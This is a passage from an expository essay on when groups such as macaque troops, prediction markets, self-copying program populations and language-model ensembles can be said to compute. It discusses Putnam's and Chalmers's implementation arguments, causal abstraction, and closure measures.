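The simple product fitted these three measures together with an *r*² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. The number of senders alone gave an *r*² of only 0.45. The fit was much better for the most powerful quarter of the animals than for the least powerful, whose scores were close together.

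This is strong evidence that the signals contain information about power, but weaker evidence that the animals use it. A strong macaque might receive many signals and little retaliation simply because it is strong, even if no other animal takes the signals into account. Two observations count against that explanation. Power does not map directly onto body size or even fighting ability, according to *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, and individuals seem to keep rough track of how many signals they receive and from how many others. A more direct test would change the signals an animal receives without changing how well it fights.

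One use of power is policing, in which an animal steps into a fight between others without taking sides. *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system* reports that three males and one female did most of the effective policing in the study group and held the top four places in the power ranking. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan, de Waal and Krakauer (2006) temporarily removed the main policing animals. The other macaques then groomed, played and sat with fewer partners, and their networks broke up into tighter cliques.

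The removal experiment shows that policing benefits the group, so an accurate estimate of power is useful. An animal that overestimates its power and intervenes may also get hurt, which makes it clear what counts as an error. But the experiment can't show that the signals produce the estimate, because it removed animals that act on the estimate and left the signals among the others in place. The removed animals were also the most powerful, so their absence may have had effects besides the loss of policing.

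### What prices can work out

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that prices pool knowledge that no single person has. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and its users economise, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek stressed that nobody designed this mechanism. However, he was writing about economic systems in general and didn't specify which questions people can use prices to answer.

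*Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow, Pennock and Sami, 2003) answers this question for a simple market. Each of *n* traders knows one bit, 0 or 1. A security pays one dollar if a certain function of all the bits equals 1, and nothing otherwise. The traders start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of bits is. In each round, every trader bids what she expects the security to pay, the market announces the average bid as the price, and the traders revise their expectations. The market has computed the function if the price settles at the correct payment.

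Suppose there are three traders, each holding a bit set by a fair coin toss, and the security pays $1 if most of the bits are 1. A trader who holds a 1 expects 75 cents, since the security pays unless both of the others hold 0. A trader who holds a 0 expects 25 cents.

| Traders holding 1 | First price | Second price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 cents | 0 |
| 1 | 42 cents | 0 |
| 2 | 58 cents | 1 dollar |
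| 3 | 75 cents | 1 dollar |

The first price tells everyone how many traders hold a 1, so by the second round they all know the answer.

Now suppose there are two traders and the security pays if exactly one of them holds a 1, which is a parity question. Their two bits together determine the answer. But each trader, whatever her own bit, thinks the other is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, so she bids 50 cents. The price is 50 cents in every case, so the traders learn nothing from it and it never changes.

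The theorem explains the difference. Majority is a weighted threshold function, like the threshold conditions that population protocols can decide, but with a separate weight for each trader's bit. The price reaches the right value within *n* rounds for any weighted threshold function, whatever beliefs the traders share at the start. For any other function, some shared starting beliefs keep the price from ever reaching the right value.

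Threshold functions succeed because the price keeps revealing new information until the payment is certain. If the price stops revealing anything new, a result about common knowledge implies that all the traders expect the same payment, and that a trader with the opposite bit would expect it too. So neither a single bit nor any weighted sum of the bits is correlated with the payment. But a threshold security pays exactly when a weighted sum is high enough, so that sum and the payment must be correlated unless the payment is already certain. The price can therefore stop only at zero or one dollar.

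If the function is not a threshold function, no choice of weights separates the combinations of bits that pay from those that don't. There are then beliefs under which each bit is just as likely to be 1 when the security pays as when it doesn't, so a trader learns nothing about the payoff from her own bit. For parity with two traders, this happens when the bits are independent fair coin flips.

Markets can sometimes compute parity. If each bit has a 60 per cent chance of being 1, a trader who holds a 1 bids 40 cents and a trader who holds a 0 bids 60. The price is 40, 50 or 60 cents, depending on how many 1s there are, so everyone can work out the answer. But if the chance is 50.1 per cent, the possible prices differ by only a tenth of a cent, and a little noise in the bids would hide the difference.

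The theorem assumes that traders bid honestly, reason perfectly and share their starting beliefs. A real trader may hide what she knows to profit from it later, so the result is not evidence that actual markets compute threshold functions. The model is also more designed than Hayek's tin market. Whoever issues the security specifies the function, and Feigenbaum and colleagues specified the bidding rules, although no trader needs to know how to combine the bits. Nobody specified a function or bidding rules for the tin market, so it is a better example of undesigned computation, but it is much less clear what the right price of tin would be.

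### Programs that copy themselves

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied a population of programs in which neither selection nor a user sets a task at the start. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing or serve as data. In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs it as one program for a limited number of steps, and separates the two strings again. The instructions can copy and change bytes anywhere in the joined string, so either program may overwrite itself or its partner.

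In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within about 16,000 rounds. One of these programs was a short loop that copied a byte onto its partner, then moved the reading position one way and the writing position the other. The copy came out backwards but still worked, because the program read the same in both directions. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole population, since many copies of one string compress to a much smaller size than random bytes.

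Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran several controls to find out where the self-copiers came from. In the standard runs, 0.024 per cent of bytes changed at random, but self-copiers took over about as often without this mutation. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, they took over in about half the runs. A hand-written self-copier added at the start took over in 22 per cent of runs stopped after 128 rounds. Without one, takeovers happened in only 3 of 1,000 such runs, so self-copiers were rarely present from the start. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

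Two of the same researchers have since helped to revise that conclusion. Compression reveals a self-copier only after it has spread, so Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests single programs. It places a program beside random bytes, runs the pair, places the result beside new random bytes, and after five such runs checks how much of the program has survived. With it, they counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first self-copier:

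| How the programs arose | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the population | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, at frequencies measured in the population | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Replacing whole programs changes far more bytes than interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried random mutation at rates close to those seen in the population. Mutation with the last set of frequencies still found self-copiers sooner than interaction did, but mutation with all bytes equally likely took at least 40 times as long as interaction. Random search is therefore faster than interaction only with suitable byte frequencies, and the people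 who chose the best ones knew which bytes were useful. Even so, the experiment removes the reason to think that interaction is especially good at finding self-copiers. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in another language, Lisp.

Interaction is still necessary for self-copiers to spread, since a program that never meets another cannot overwrite it. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined strings beyond a set limit, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over. By contrast, in the 2024 experiments with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, a hand-written self-copier often took over the population, but none appeared from a random start in billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant of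 the language allowed one of 25 bytes, but none appeared there either.

Each program in these populations computes, since it runs instructions. It is harder to say what the population computes, because nobody gives it a question or uses its final state as an answer. Selection begins once programs copy themselves with occasional changes. Later programs contain a copying loop because their ancestors copied themselves, so by Wright's account the loop's function is copying, and a faulty copy is an error. But this is a function within a single program, and it doesn't follow that the population's function is to fill up with copies.

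An older experiment shows that a program can take over a population without the population working anything out. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a population built by Walter Fontana in which programs took other programs as input and produced new ones. The population often filled up with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because applying one identity function to another produces a third. Takeovers depend on the exchange of information, but nobody has yet identified a definite function that such a population computes as a whole.

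### Does "computation" add anything?

A sceptic can similarly complain that the rules by which shiners speed up, slow down and follow their neighbours already predict where the school goes, so calling the process a computation may only add a fashionable word. Wolpert and Korbel lend this complaint some support. They include animal swarms and modern economies among systems that come without a decoding and so can fit many different computations.

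The best reply is that describing a group's function and method lets us predict which changes will cause errors. Shiners and tetras both find dark water, but by different methods. If partitions kept the fish from seeing each other, tetras should still find the dark, but shiners should not. The original experiment bears out the prediction for shiners. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Sensing* extends it to the wild, warning that if other species rely on the same mechanism, breaking up their populations could destroy their ability to follow gradients over long distances. A sceptic could get the same predictions by simulating every fish, but the simulation would show only that the fish had moved differently. Counting that movement as an error requires a description of the function.

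The description of the macaques suggests an experiment. Another formula that Brush and colleagues tried multiplies the number of signals by a measure of how evenly they come from different senders, which is zero if there is only one sender. It fits the records almost as well as the simple product, with an *r*² of 0.91. If one animal began to signal to another constantly, macaques should overrate the receiver's power if they judge it by counting signals, but not if they also consider how widely the signals are spread. We can't tell from the existing records which they do, because animals that received many signals also received them from many others.

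The market model is the strongest reply because it predicts failure from the question alone. The same traders, with the same bits and bidding rules, find the answer if the security's payoff depends on the majority of the bits, but may get stuck forever if it depends on their parity. Following the bids round by round would show each of these outcomes, but not the general result that the market works for every weighted threshold function and can fail for every other function.

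Nobody has yet made a prediction of this kind about a whole population of programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest self-copying program largely determines how likely one is to appear. They may well be right, but their claim is about how hard self-copying programs are to find, and it would be equally true if the population computed nothing.

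## How can a real computation be told from one read into the data?

Animal swarms and economies come without a decoding, so anyone who claims that one of them computes has to supply it. Some philosophers have argued that this makes such claims empty. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, meaning every abstract machine with a finite number of states. Even a rock would then run every such machine. John Searle argued similarly, but more loosely, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Both were attacking the theory that a mind is a program, but their arguments also apply to claims about groups. If even a rock computes shortest paths, we learn nothing about ants from the claim that a colony does.

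### A table that fits anything

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the three premises of Putnam's proof. The first is that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. The second is that an observer may group any total states he likes and count them as one state of the machine. The third is that a system implements the machine if the grouped states follow one another in the order the machine's rule prescribes. *Physical Computing* (2022) calls a view of this kind the "simple mapping account."

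Putnam's example uses a system observed from 12:00 to 12:07 and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and so goes through ABABABA. He divides the time into seven one-minute intervals. He counts every total state the system is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and every total state in the other three minutes as B. Since no total state occurs twice, none counts as both A and B, and the system goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any machine without inputs, over a period of any length.

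It also works on a log of ten agents. The agents below stand in a ring, and each takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. They start with six As and four Bs and reach consensus after four steps.

| Tick | The ten agents | Read as two numbers | Read as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AABABABABA | 48, 30 | 3 4 1 2 |
| 1 | AAABABABAA | 30, 18 | 3 1 4 2 |
| 2 | AAAABABAAA | 18, 12 | 1 3 4 2 |
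| 3 | AAAAABAAAA | 12, 6 | 1 3 2 4 |
| 4 | AAAAAAAAAA | 6, 0 | 1 2 3 4 |

The third column shows Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each step replaces the pair with its smaller number and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller, until the remainder is 0. An observer who uses this column as a lookup table can report that the agents have found the greatest common divisor of 48 and 30, which is 6. An observer who uses the last column can report that the same agents, in the same four steps, have sorted a list by swapping neighbouring items. Any other four-step program would fit equally well, even one that returns to an earlier state, because the table can assign the same reading to two rows.

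### What would have happened otherwise

Some critics object that a state such as "whatever the rock was like in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute" is unnatural. Chalmers doubts that anyone can make this objection precise, because there seems to be no objective test for which states are natural. His own objection is that Putnam matched a single run of the machine, while the machine's rule covers every state it could be in. A system implements the machine only if it would go from any state that stands for P, however it got into that state, to one that stands for whatever follows P.

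This is counterfactual support, and the rock lacks it for two reasons. In slightly different surroundings, the rock would have gone through different total states, and the table has no entries for those. The table also has no entries for machine states that did not occur during those seven minutes.

The ring has a stronger claim to be computing than the rock because its rule is reliable. Whenever the agents are in the tick 2 configuration, for example, they move to the tick 3 configuration. So the ring does implement a machine with five states that moves down the third column and stops at the bottom. But Euclid's method also works for 34 and 21, which takes seven divisions and passes through eight different pairs. The ring either settles within four ticks or flips forever between two patterns, so it never passes through more than five different configurations and cannot run Euclid's method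 on 34 and 21 under any table, however contrived.

Honest misreadings fail in the same way. The number of Bs in the log goes 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, so even without a lookup table, someone might conclude that the ring counts down to zero. But if the four Bs start side by side, they stay there and the count remains at four.

Chalmers then works out how a defender of Putnam could answer him. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long sequence of states, and a dial with many positions, which stays where it is set. Someone writes a table that assigns a different dial position to each starting pair of numbers. When the dial is at the position for 34 and 21 and the clock shows 3, the table lists the system's state as 8 and 5, the pair that Euclid's method reaches after three divisions. The system now passes the test for every pair in the table, even though the clock only ticks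 and the person who wrote the table did all the dividing.

Chalmers concludes that machines without inputs are too simple to be worth attributing to anything, because their states only follow one another in a line. A machine with inputs must be able to go from one state to several others, depending on the input. Putnam granted that observers cannot match inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. He claimed only that a system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

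Chalmers finds that something close to this is true if the system also has a dial and keeps a full record of its inputs. He imagines a device that outputs 0 whatever it receives, and a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the device is given a dial and a full record of its inputs, it counts as running the prime test.

Many groups keep some kind of record, such as ants' trails or a committee's minutes. The more completely a group's state reflects its past inputs, the easier it is to attribute a method to the group that it never used. Correct outputs for many inputs are therefore good evidence of which function a group computes, but poor evidence of the method it uses.

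Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers by falling back on a weaker claim about traces. A trace is the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it executes a program, and Bishop argues that every open system implements such a trace over a finite time. This may be enough against Bishop's target, the idea that psychological states are states of a program. It is less of a problem for claims about computation. A calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2, but would also show 4 for 2 + 3, does not add. One could still say that it traced an addition on this occasion, but only in a sense that also applies to a rock.

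Even a group that nobody designed, used or observed can have counterfactual support, although an investigator can usually establish this only by experiment.

### Machines with parts

To rule out the device with a dial and a record, Chalmers turns to machines whose states have several components, such as the squares of a Turing machine's tape or the cells of a cellular automaton. He requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The system must also behave correctly when the components occur in new combinations.

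Both readings of the log fail this test without further experiment. Euclid's method works on two numbers, so one set of agents would have to hold the first number and a different set the second. Between ticks 3 and 4 both numbers change, from 12 and 6 to 6 and 0, but only one agent changes its choice, so no way of dividing up the ten agents works. The sorting reading fails for the same reason, because its last swap changes two places in the list at once.

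In theory, a computation can still be read into a system that meets Chalmers's definition. He describes a system in which every component copies the full state of all the components at every step, so that a table can assign the right reading to each. With three components, the system triples in size with each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as large as at the start, and soon after that it is larger than the known universe. Chalmers thinks such a system lacks the right causal structure and that his definition ought to exclude it, but he leaves open how.

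Chalmers also admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers with virtual memory move an item from place to place as space becomes free. The ring that classifies density similarly stores information in moving borders rather than in fixed cells. One of his suggestions is to show first that the system implements a detailed machine, and then to relate that machine mathematically to a simpler one. Crutchfield and colleagues follow this pattern when they move from cells to particles, and the same filter works on every run.

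This approach suits groups well because they are already divided into agents, but it doesn't always leave a single answer. The philosopher Oron Shagrir objects that one system can implement several automata at the same time. Suppose three birds can each be calm, uneasy or alarmed, and the third watches the other two. It is alarmed if both are alarmed, calm if both are calm, and uneasy otherwise. If only "alarmed" counts as yes, the third bird's state is yes only when both of the others' states are, which is the logical operation AND. If "uneasy" also counts as yes, its state is yes whenever at least one of the others' states is, which is OR. Both readings hold for all nine possible inputs, and both respect the division into birds.

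Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton. He considers this harmless because there is still an objective fact about which automata a system implements, and few systems will implement any given complex one. This is a good answer to Putnam, but it doesn't help a biologist who wants to know whether the birds compute AND or OR.

### Function, content and use

Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Physical Computation* (2015) that a system computes only if it is a mechanism with computing as one of its functions. Its parts work together to turn some states into others by a rule that depends only on differences between the states, so the same computation could run on voltages or beads. A rock has no such function, however well a table fits its states. The function can also help to decide whether AND or OR better describes the third bird. OR fits better if the bird's responses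 help it survive because it takes off as soon as it is uneasy, and AND fits better if they help because it saves its energy until it is alarmed.

On this view, a group needs no designer, because natural selection can give it a function. But a group that serves no goal of its own or of anyone else, like ten agents who reach consensus unobserved, does not compute. One difficulty is that whether a group computes then depends on facts outside the group, so two schools of fish could behave identically under every possible condition while only one of them computes. It can also be unclear whether a function belongs to the group or to its members. In the simulations by Hein and colleagues, selection acted on individuals, so one could say that the function of the evolved rules is to feed each fish and that the school as a whole has no function.

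Shagrir looks instead at the states' content, meaning what they are about. If the third bird's unease means "at least one neighbour has seen a hawk", then the birds compute OR. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use three conditions for a state to represent something during a task: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information to do the task, and the state can be wrong. The macaques' signals clearly meet the first condition, since they track how the animals fare in fights. They also meet the third, since they could be wrong about an animal's power. The existing records don't show whether the macaques use the signals, as the second condition requires.

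Using content to identify a real computation risks circularity. Philosophers commonly hold that an internal state gets its content from its causal role, but the roles we find in a system depend on which computation we attribute to it. Geiger and colleagues point out that loose standards for attributing computations would therefore allow too many claims about content. Content helps only if something else fixes what the inputs and outputs are about. Brightness fixes this for a school of shiners, but nothing does for As and Bs on a ring with no designer and no user.

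*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) defines a physical system as computing only when a user runs it to learn the result of an abstract process. Someone who wants to add the binary numbers 01 and 10 encodes them as voltages, lets the device run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. The device is an adder because its result matches the one she would get by adding on paper. A physicist testing a theory works out the result on paper and checks it against the system, whereas someone using the system to compute already trusts the theory and doesn't need to work out the result separately.

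Horsman and colleagues therefore require a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode inputs and decode outputs, at least one operation that turns inputs into outputs, and agreement between the device's decoded result and the result of the abstract computation. The lookup table for the log fails because the observer had to run Euclid's method himself before he could fill it in, so nobody could use it to find a greatest common divisor.

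This account's implications are less clear for a group without a user. Horsman and colleagues require a "computational entity" that uses the system, but they say it need not be human or conscious, so the macaques might qualify as users of their own signals. But macaques have no tested theory of signalling, and *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) defines a computer as a device that has a good theory and is usually highly engineered. If we take the demand for a theory literally, few animal groups compute until a scientist uses them as instruments, but if we relax it, almost anything that benefits from a process could count as its user.

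These accounts disagree mostly about groups that nobody uses. Such a group may still implement a definite computation in Chalmers's sense, and an investigator can discover that it does. Implementation alone gives no reason to prefer this computation over others that fit equally well, or to call a departure from it an error. Function, content and use can each supply those reasons, but only for a reading that already has counterfactual support.

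### How much work do the maps do?

Wolpert and Korbel aim to cover constructed and non-constructed computers with one definition, and they admit that the line between the two is blurred. Someone who altered a natural turbulent flow so that it carried out a chosen computation would, strictly speaking, have constructed a computer, though most of it came from nature. They also imagine an alien computer that no human built but that arrives with its manual, so its finders would know the right decoding.

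For both kinds of computer, they use the condition that the ten agents who saw everything met, with the notation for time restored. One system *emulates* another if

*f*(*t*, *t*′, φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*)).

The machine's rule *g* and the system's rule *f* now both run from time *t* to a later time *t*′. To check the condition, an investigator can pick any system state that stands for *y*, let the system run until *t*′, and decode the result. The decoded result must match the machine's state at *t*′.

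This condition covers every state of the machine, so it has counterfactual support built in. But it does not exclude the lookup table for the log. If the machine has only the five states in the third column and stays at 6, 0 once it gets there, the ring emulates it perfectly. Wolpert and Korbel accept such results. They want to find the whole set of machines that a system emulates, and they call the question of which one is *the* computation ill-posed.

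For a universal system, the set is infinite. Such a system can run any program and has a standard way of entering a program *p* with its data *x*. Suppose *p* is a program that finds greatest common divisors. If we consider only the starting states that contain this program and treat *x* alone as the input, then under this decoding the system only finds greatest common divisors. Every other program gives another decoding, and there are infinitely many programs. This version of the argument covers only the system's starting and final states, but Wolpert and Korbel say that with more work it extends to the steps in between.

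An observer can also credit the system with computation that was done in the encoding or the decoding. Suppose somebody claims that a row of agents who never change their choices can test whether a number is prime. To enter a number, he writes it along the row in As and Bs, then sets one further agent to A if the number is prime and to B if it is not. To get the result, he looks at that agent. The result is right for every number, but he worked it out himself when he entered the number.

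Wolpert and Korbel propose to prevent this by limiting how much computation both maps can take. A natural limit is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps needed to compute each map grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This is also a practical requirement, since otherwise nobody could start the system or read its output in reasonable time. The limit may be too strict for harder computations, so they suggest allowing maps that are about as hard to compute as the computation itself.

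For these groups, however, the limit is often too generous. Counting votes takes about as many steps as there are votes, so a decoder could find the majority from the agents' starting choices while staying well within the limit, and the group would contribute nothing. When agents reach consensus, the decoder only has to look at one of them, so the group has combined the votes. Whether the computation is real therefore depends on how much work the maps do compared with the group.

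A polynomial-time limit also doesn't rule out a small, fixed lookup table. The table for the log has only five rows, so looking something up in it takes almost no time. But the table is as long as the log it explains, while a rule such as "read the count of As" takes one line and applies to all 1,024 configurations.

### Swapping internal states

Researchers who study neural networks face the same problem, but they can record and change every internal state. Many rely on *causal abstraction*, in which a proposed algorithm must predict both the network's ordinary outputs and the effects of changing its internal states.

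Geiger and colleagues give the example of a task with two pairs of objects, where the right answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on one input and replace the internal state that supposedly holds whether the second pair matches with the corresponding state from a run on another input. If the second pair matches in one input but not the other, the network's answer should flip.

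The same test works on a group. In the four-state voting protocol, strong votes A and B cancel in pairs, and the survivors convert the weak votes a and b. Suppose five agents hold a, a, A, a and b, shortly before they all agree on A. If the strong votes record the margin between A and B, replacing the single A with a strong B from a run that B was winning should reverse the result. It does, because the strong B eventually converts the three agents that still answer A after the swap. Changing one of the weak votes instead doesn't change the outcome.

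In the protocol it is obvious where to look, but in a trained network the relevant information is usually spread across many neurons. In earlier work on the task with two pairs, Geiger and others found no separate sets of neurons that matched the steps of the algorithm. They found a match only after rotating the space of the neurons' joint activity. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which transformations the researcher allows.

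Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there are no restrictions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, given some fairly mild conditions. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's steps, its layers must keep different inputs distinct, and each layer must still be able to produce every output. This is a stronger form of Putnam's result, since the match now covers swaps of internal states as well as a single run.

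Their experiments went further than the theorem. On the task with two pairs, flexible non-linear maps made networks with random, untrained weights respond to swaps as the algorithm predicts in more than 80 per cent of cases. The figure reached 100 per cent for untrained language models on a task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Untrained models cannot do this task at all, so the maps must have supplied the algorithm.

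Two other results suggest how to detect this. Sutter and colleagues found that a map had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. When they allowed only linear maps, such as rotations, the match improved roughly as the language model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. They lean towards linear maps for this reason, but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

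Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm even under a very complicated map, because the map shows how to control the network. But they say that not every such claim explains much. A good explanation should predict what happens in new circumstances. If a child passes the test with shapes and faces because she compares two comparisons, she should also pass it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, passing the original test did not show that she was comparing comparisons.

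The same problem arises with animal groups and markets. A biologist who trains a powerful network to decode the positions of 200 fish can easily end up with a decoder that does the computing itself. Swapping internal states is also much harder in living groups. When Flack and colleagues removed the policing macaques, they took out whole animals, which is a cruder change than replacing one signal with another.

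### Criteria for a claim about a group

Someone who claims that a group computes a particular function should do the following:

1. State the possible inputs and the right output for each, without simply copying out what the group does.
2. Fix the encoding and decoding before looking at the runs that will test the claim.
3. Keep both maps simple. They should do much less work than the group supposedly does, and take much less space to write down than the records they explain.
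4. Test inputs that did not occur in the original records, including hard ones such as near-ties and ones of a new kind.
5. If the claim is also about the group's method, identify what holds each intermediate result, whether agents, the pattern they form or traces in their surroundings. Then change or swap these and check that the outcome changes as the method predicts.
6. Say what would count as an error and why. The reason may be that somebody set a task, that selection favoured a certain result, or that somebody relies on it. If there is no such reason, claim only that the group implements the function, possibly along with others.
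7. Apply the same analysis to a group that cannot be computing the function, such as one with scrambled rules, and check that it finds nothing there. Rule out simpler explanations too, such as a built-in bias towards one answer.
8. Show that the result depends on interaction, for example by cutting off communication between the agents.

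## When does a computation belong to the group and not to its members?

Suppose ten copies of a language model exchange messages about a list of numbers and then all give the correct total, as they would for other lists. The group may still not have worked out the total together. One copy may have added the numbers and told the others. The program that carries their messages may have done the addition. Or each copy may have added the numbers by itself, and all ten agree only because they have the same weights and training.

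### One member, a coordinator or a common cause

To find out whether one member computes the answer alone, an experimenter can run the group many times, each time replacing a different member with one that sends empty messages. If the group fails only when one particular member is replaced, that member probably produced the answer. This is a better test than giving each member the whole input and seeing whether it can find the answer alone, because a member that can do so may not have done so in the group.

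The replacement has to happen at the start of the run. In the four-state voting protocol, losing the agent with the last strong vote may reverse the result, even though that agent did not count the votes and a different agent would be the last to hold one in another run.

In experiments with language models, a program often decides which agent speaks next, forwards the messages and sometimes counts votes. To see how much the program contributes, a researcher can keep it and replace the agents with ones that answer without reading any messages. If ten such agents each make a guess and the program reports the most common one, the program did the counting. The researcher can also keep the original agents and use a program that only forwards messages, unaltered and in random order. The micro-state should include everything the program stores, since otherwise the researcher may credit the agents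 with that information.

Copies with the same weights tend to respond alike to the same prompt, even without communicating. A good control is to run copies alone on the same prompts and assemble them into artificial groups afterwards. Interaction cannot explain any agreement within these groups, because their members exchanged no messages. Mixing models from different companies is a weaker control, because their training data may overlap.

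### Cutting communication

Wolpert and Korbel suggest a more general test, which requires a model of the system's dynamics. The test is to cut off all communication among the parts and see how much the dynamics change. They say this measures how collective the computation is, but not what the system computes.

The effect of cutting the links between a group's members depends on what one compares. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) discusses rule 150, a cellular automaton in which each cell on a ring becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours hold an odd number of 1s between them, and 0 otherwise. The parity of the ring, meaning whether its total number of 1s is odd or even, never changes, because each cell's state enters three sums and adding a number three times has the same effect on parity as adding it once. If every link is cut, so that each cell receives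 0 from both sides, every cell keeps its state forever. The patterns then look completely different, but the parity of the ring still never changes. Someone who claims that a group computes a result should therefore measure how much cutting the links changes that result, not just how much it changes the members' behaviour.

Cutting communication can also affect members in ways unrelated to the computation. A language model that gets no replies may act as if the conversation were over. A milder control is to replace each message with one from a run that had a different input. The agents still receive messages of the usual kind, but the messages contain no information about the current input.

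### Four agents who copy one another

Even a large change caused by interaction doesn't show that a group was computing. For example, four agents might each hold 0 or 1, and at each step one agent, chosen at random, copies the state of another. No agent would ever change state without communication, so interaction accounts for every change. Whether the total of their states follows a rule of its own is a separate question.

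Suppose first that an agent can copy any of the other three, and that two agents hold 1. The number of 1s rises if the chosen agent holds 0 (a chance of 1/2) and copies one of the two 1s among the other three (a chance of 2/3), which gives 1/3. By the same reasoning it falls with a chance of 1/3, and otherwise it stays the same. If the agents stand in a ring and copy only their neighbours, the chances depend on how the 1s are arranged:

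| Who can copy whom | Arrangement | Count rises | Count falls | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 1100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Anyone | 1010 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Neighbours only | 1100 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Neighbours only | 1010 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

When any agent can copy any other, the number of agents that hold 1 is closed, meaning that the current count predicts future counts as well as the full list of states does. The count is not closed on the ring, where agents copy only their neighbors, because it doesn't include whether two agents that hold 1 are side by side.

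In the version without the ring, no single agent's state is closed, because predicting it requires knowing about the other agents. An agent that holds 1 switches to 0 with a chance of 1/12 for each 0 among the others. The count is closed even though no agent's state is, which is one clear sense in which a process can belong to a group.

Someone who only watched the ring might wrongly conclude that the count is closed, because the arrangement 1010 can occur only at the start. Each step changes at most one agent, and whenever the count returns to two from one or three, the two 1s are neighbours. After the start, a count of two therefore always has chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Someone would have to start a run with 1010 to discover the exception.

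On the ring, the count of 1s also gives the odds of each outcome, but not how long the agents will take to reach it. The count is equally likely to rise or fall in every arrangement, so two 1s have an even chance of becoming four, whether or not they start side by side. But the agents take eight steps on average to reach consensus from 1100 and seven from 1010.

### Causal states and three kinds of closure

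Rosas and colleagues give general definitions of closure, starting from software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the electrons in the transistors. The researchers want to know when natural systems also have levels that don't depend on the details below them.

Their basic tool comes from computational mechanics, which Crutchfield helped to develop. Two histories of a process belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. Suppose a school of fish turns left twice, then right twice, and repeats this forever. A right turn follows both left-left and left-right, but the turn after that is different, so the two histories belong to different causal states. The process has four causal states, one for each possible pair of latest turns. A series of fair coin tosses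 has only one, because no history changes the odds. The *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine) of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. It is the simplest model that predicts as well as the whole history.

For a group, let *X* be the sequence of micro-states and *Z* a sequence of macro-states, such as the counts. One can build an ε-machine for *Z* from its own history. One can also build a machine from the history of *X* that keeps only the distinctions that matter for the future of *Z*. Rosas and colleagues call this the *υ-machine* (upsilon-machine). They then define three kinds of closure:

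- *Z* is informationally closed if its own history gives as much information about its future as the history of *X* does.
- *Z* is causally closed if its ε-machine and its υ-machine have equivalent states, matched one to one.
- *Z* is computationally closed if the causal states of *Z* are a coarse-graining of the causal states of *X*.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, even though it concerns only the amount of information. They also prove that both imply computational closure, provided that each macro-state summarises only the present micro-state. If *Z* instead gives the previous state of *X*, for example, it can be informationally closed without being computationally closed.

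Computational closure does not imply the other two conditions, although it sounds like the strictest. Rosas and colleagues give a counterexample with four states, which one can picture as a leader and a follower. At every step, the leader tosses a fair coin and takes the result as its new state, while the follower takes the leader's previous state. If *Z* is the follower's state, then *Z* on its own is a sequence of fair coin tosses, so its ε-machine has a single causal state. A single state is a coarse-graining of any set of states, so *Z* is computationally closed. But the follower's own history gives no information about its next state, while the full micro-state gives one bit, because it includes the leader's state, which the follower will copy.

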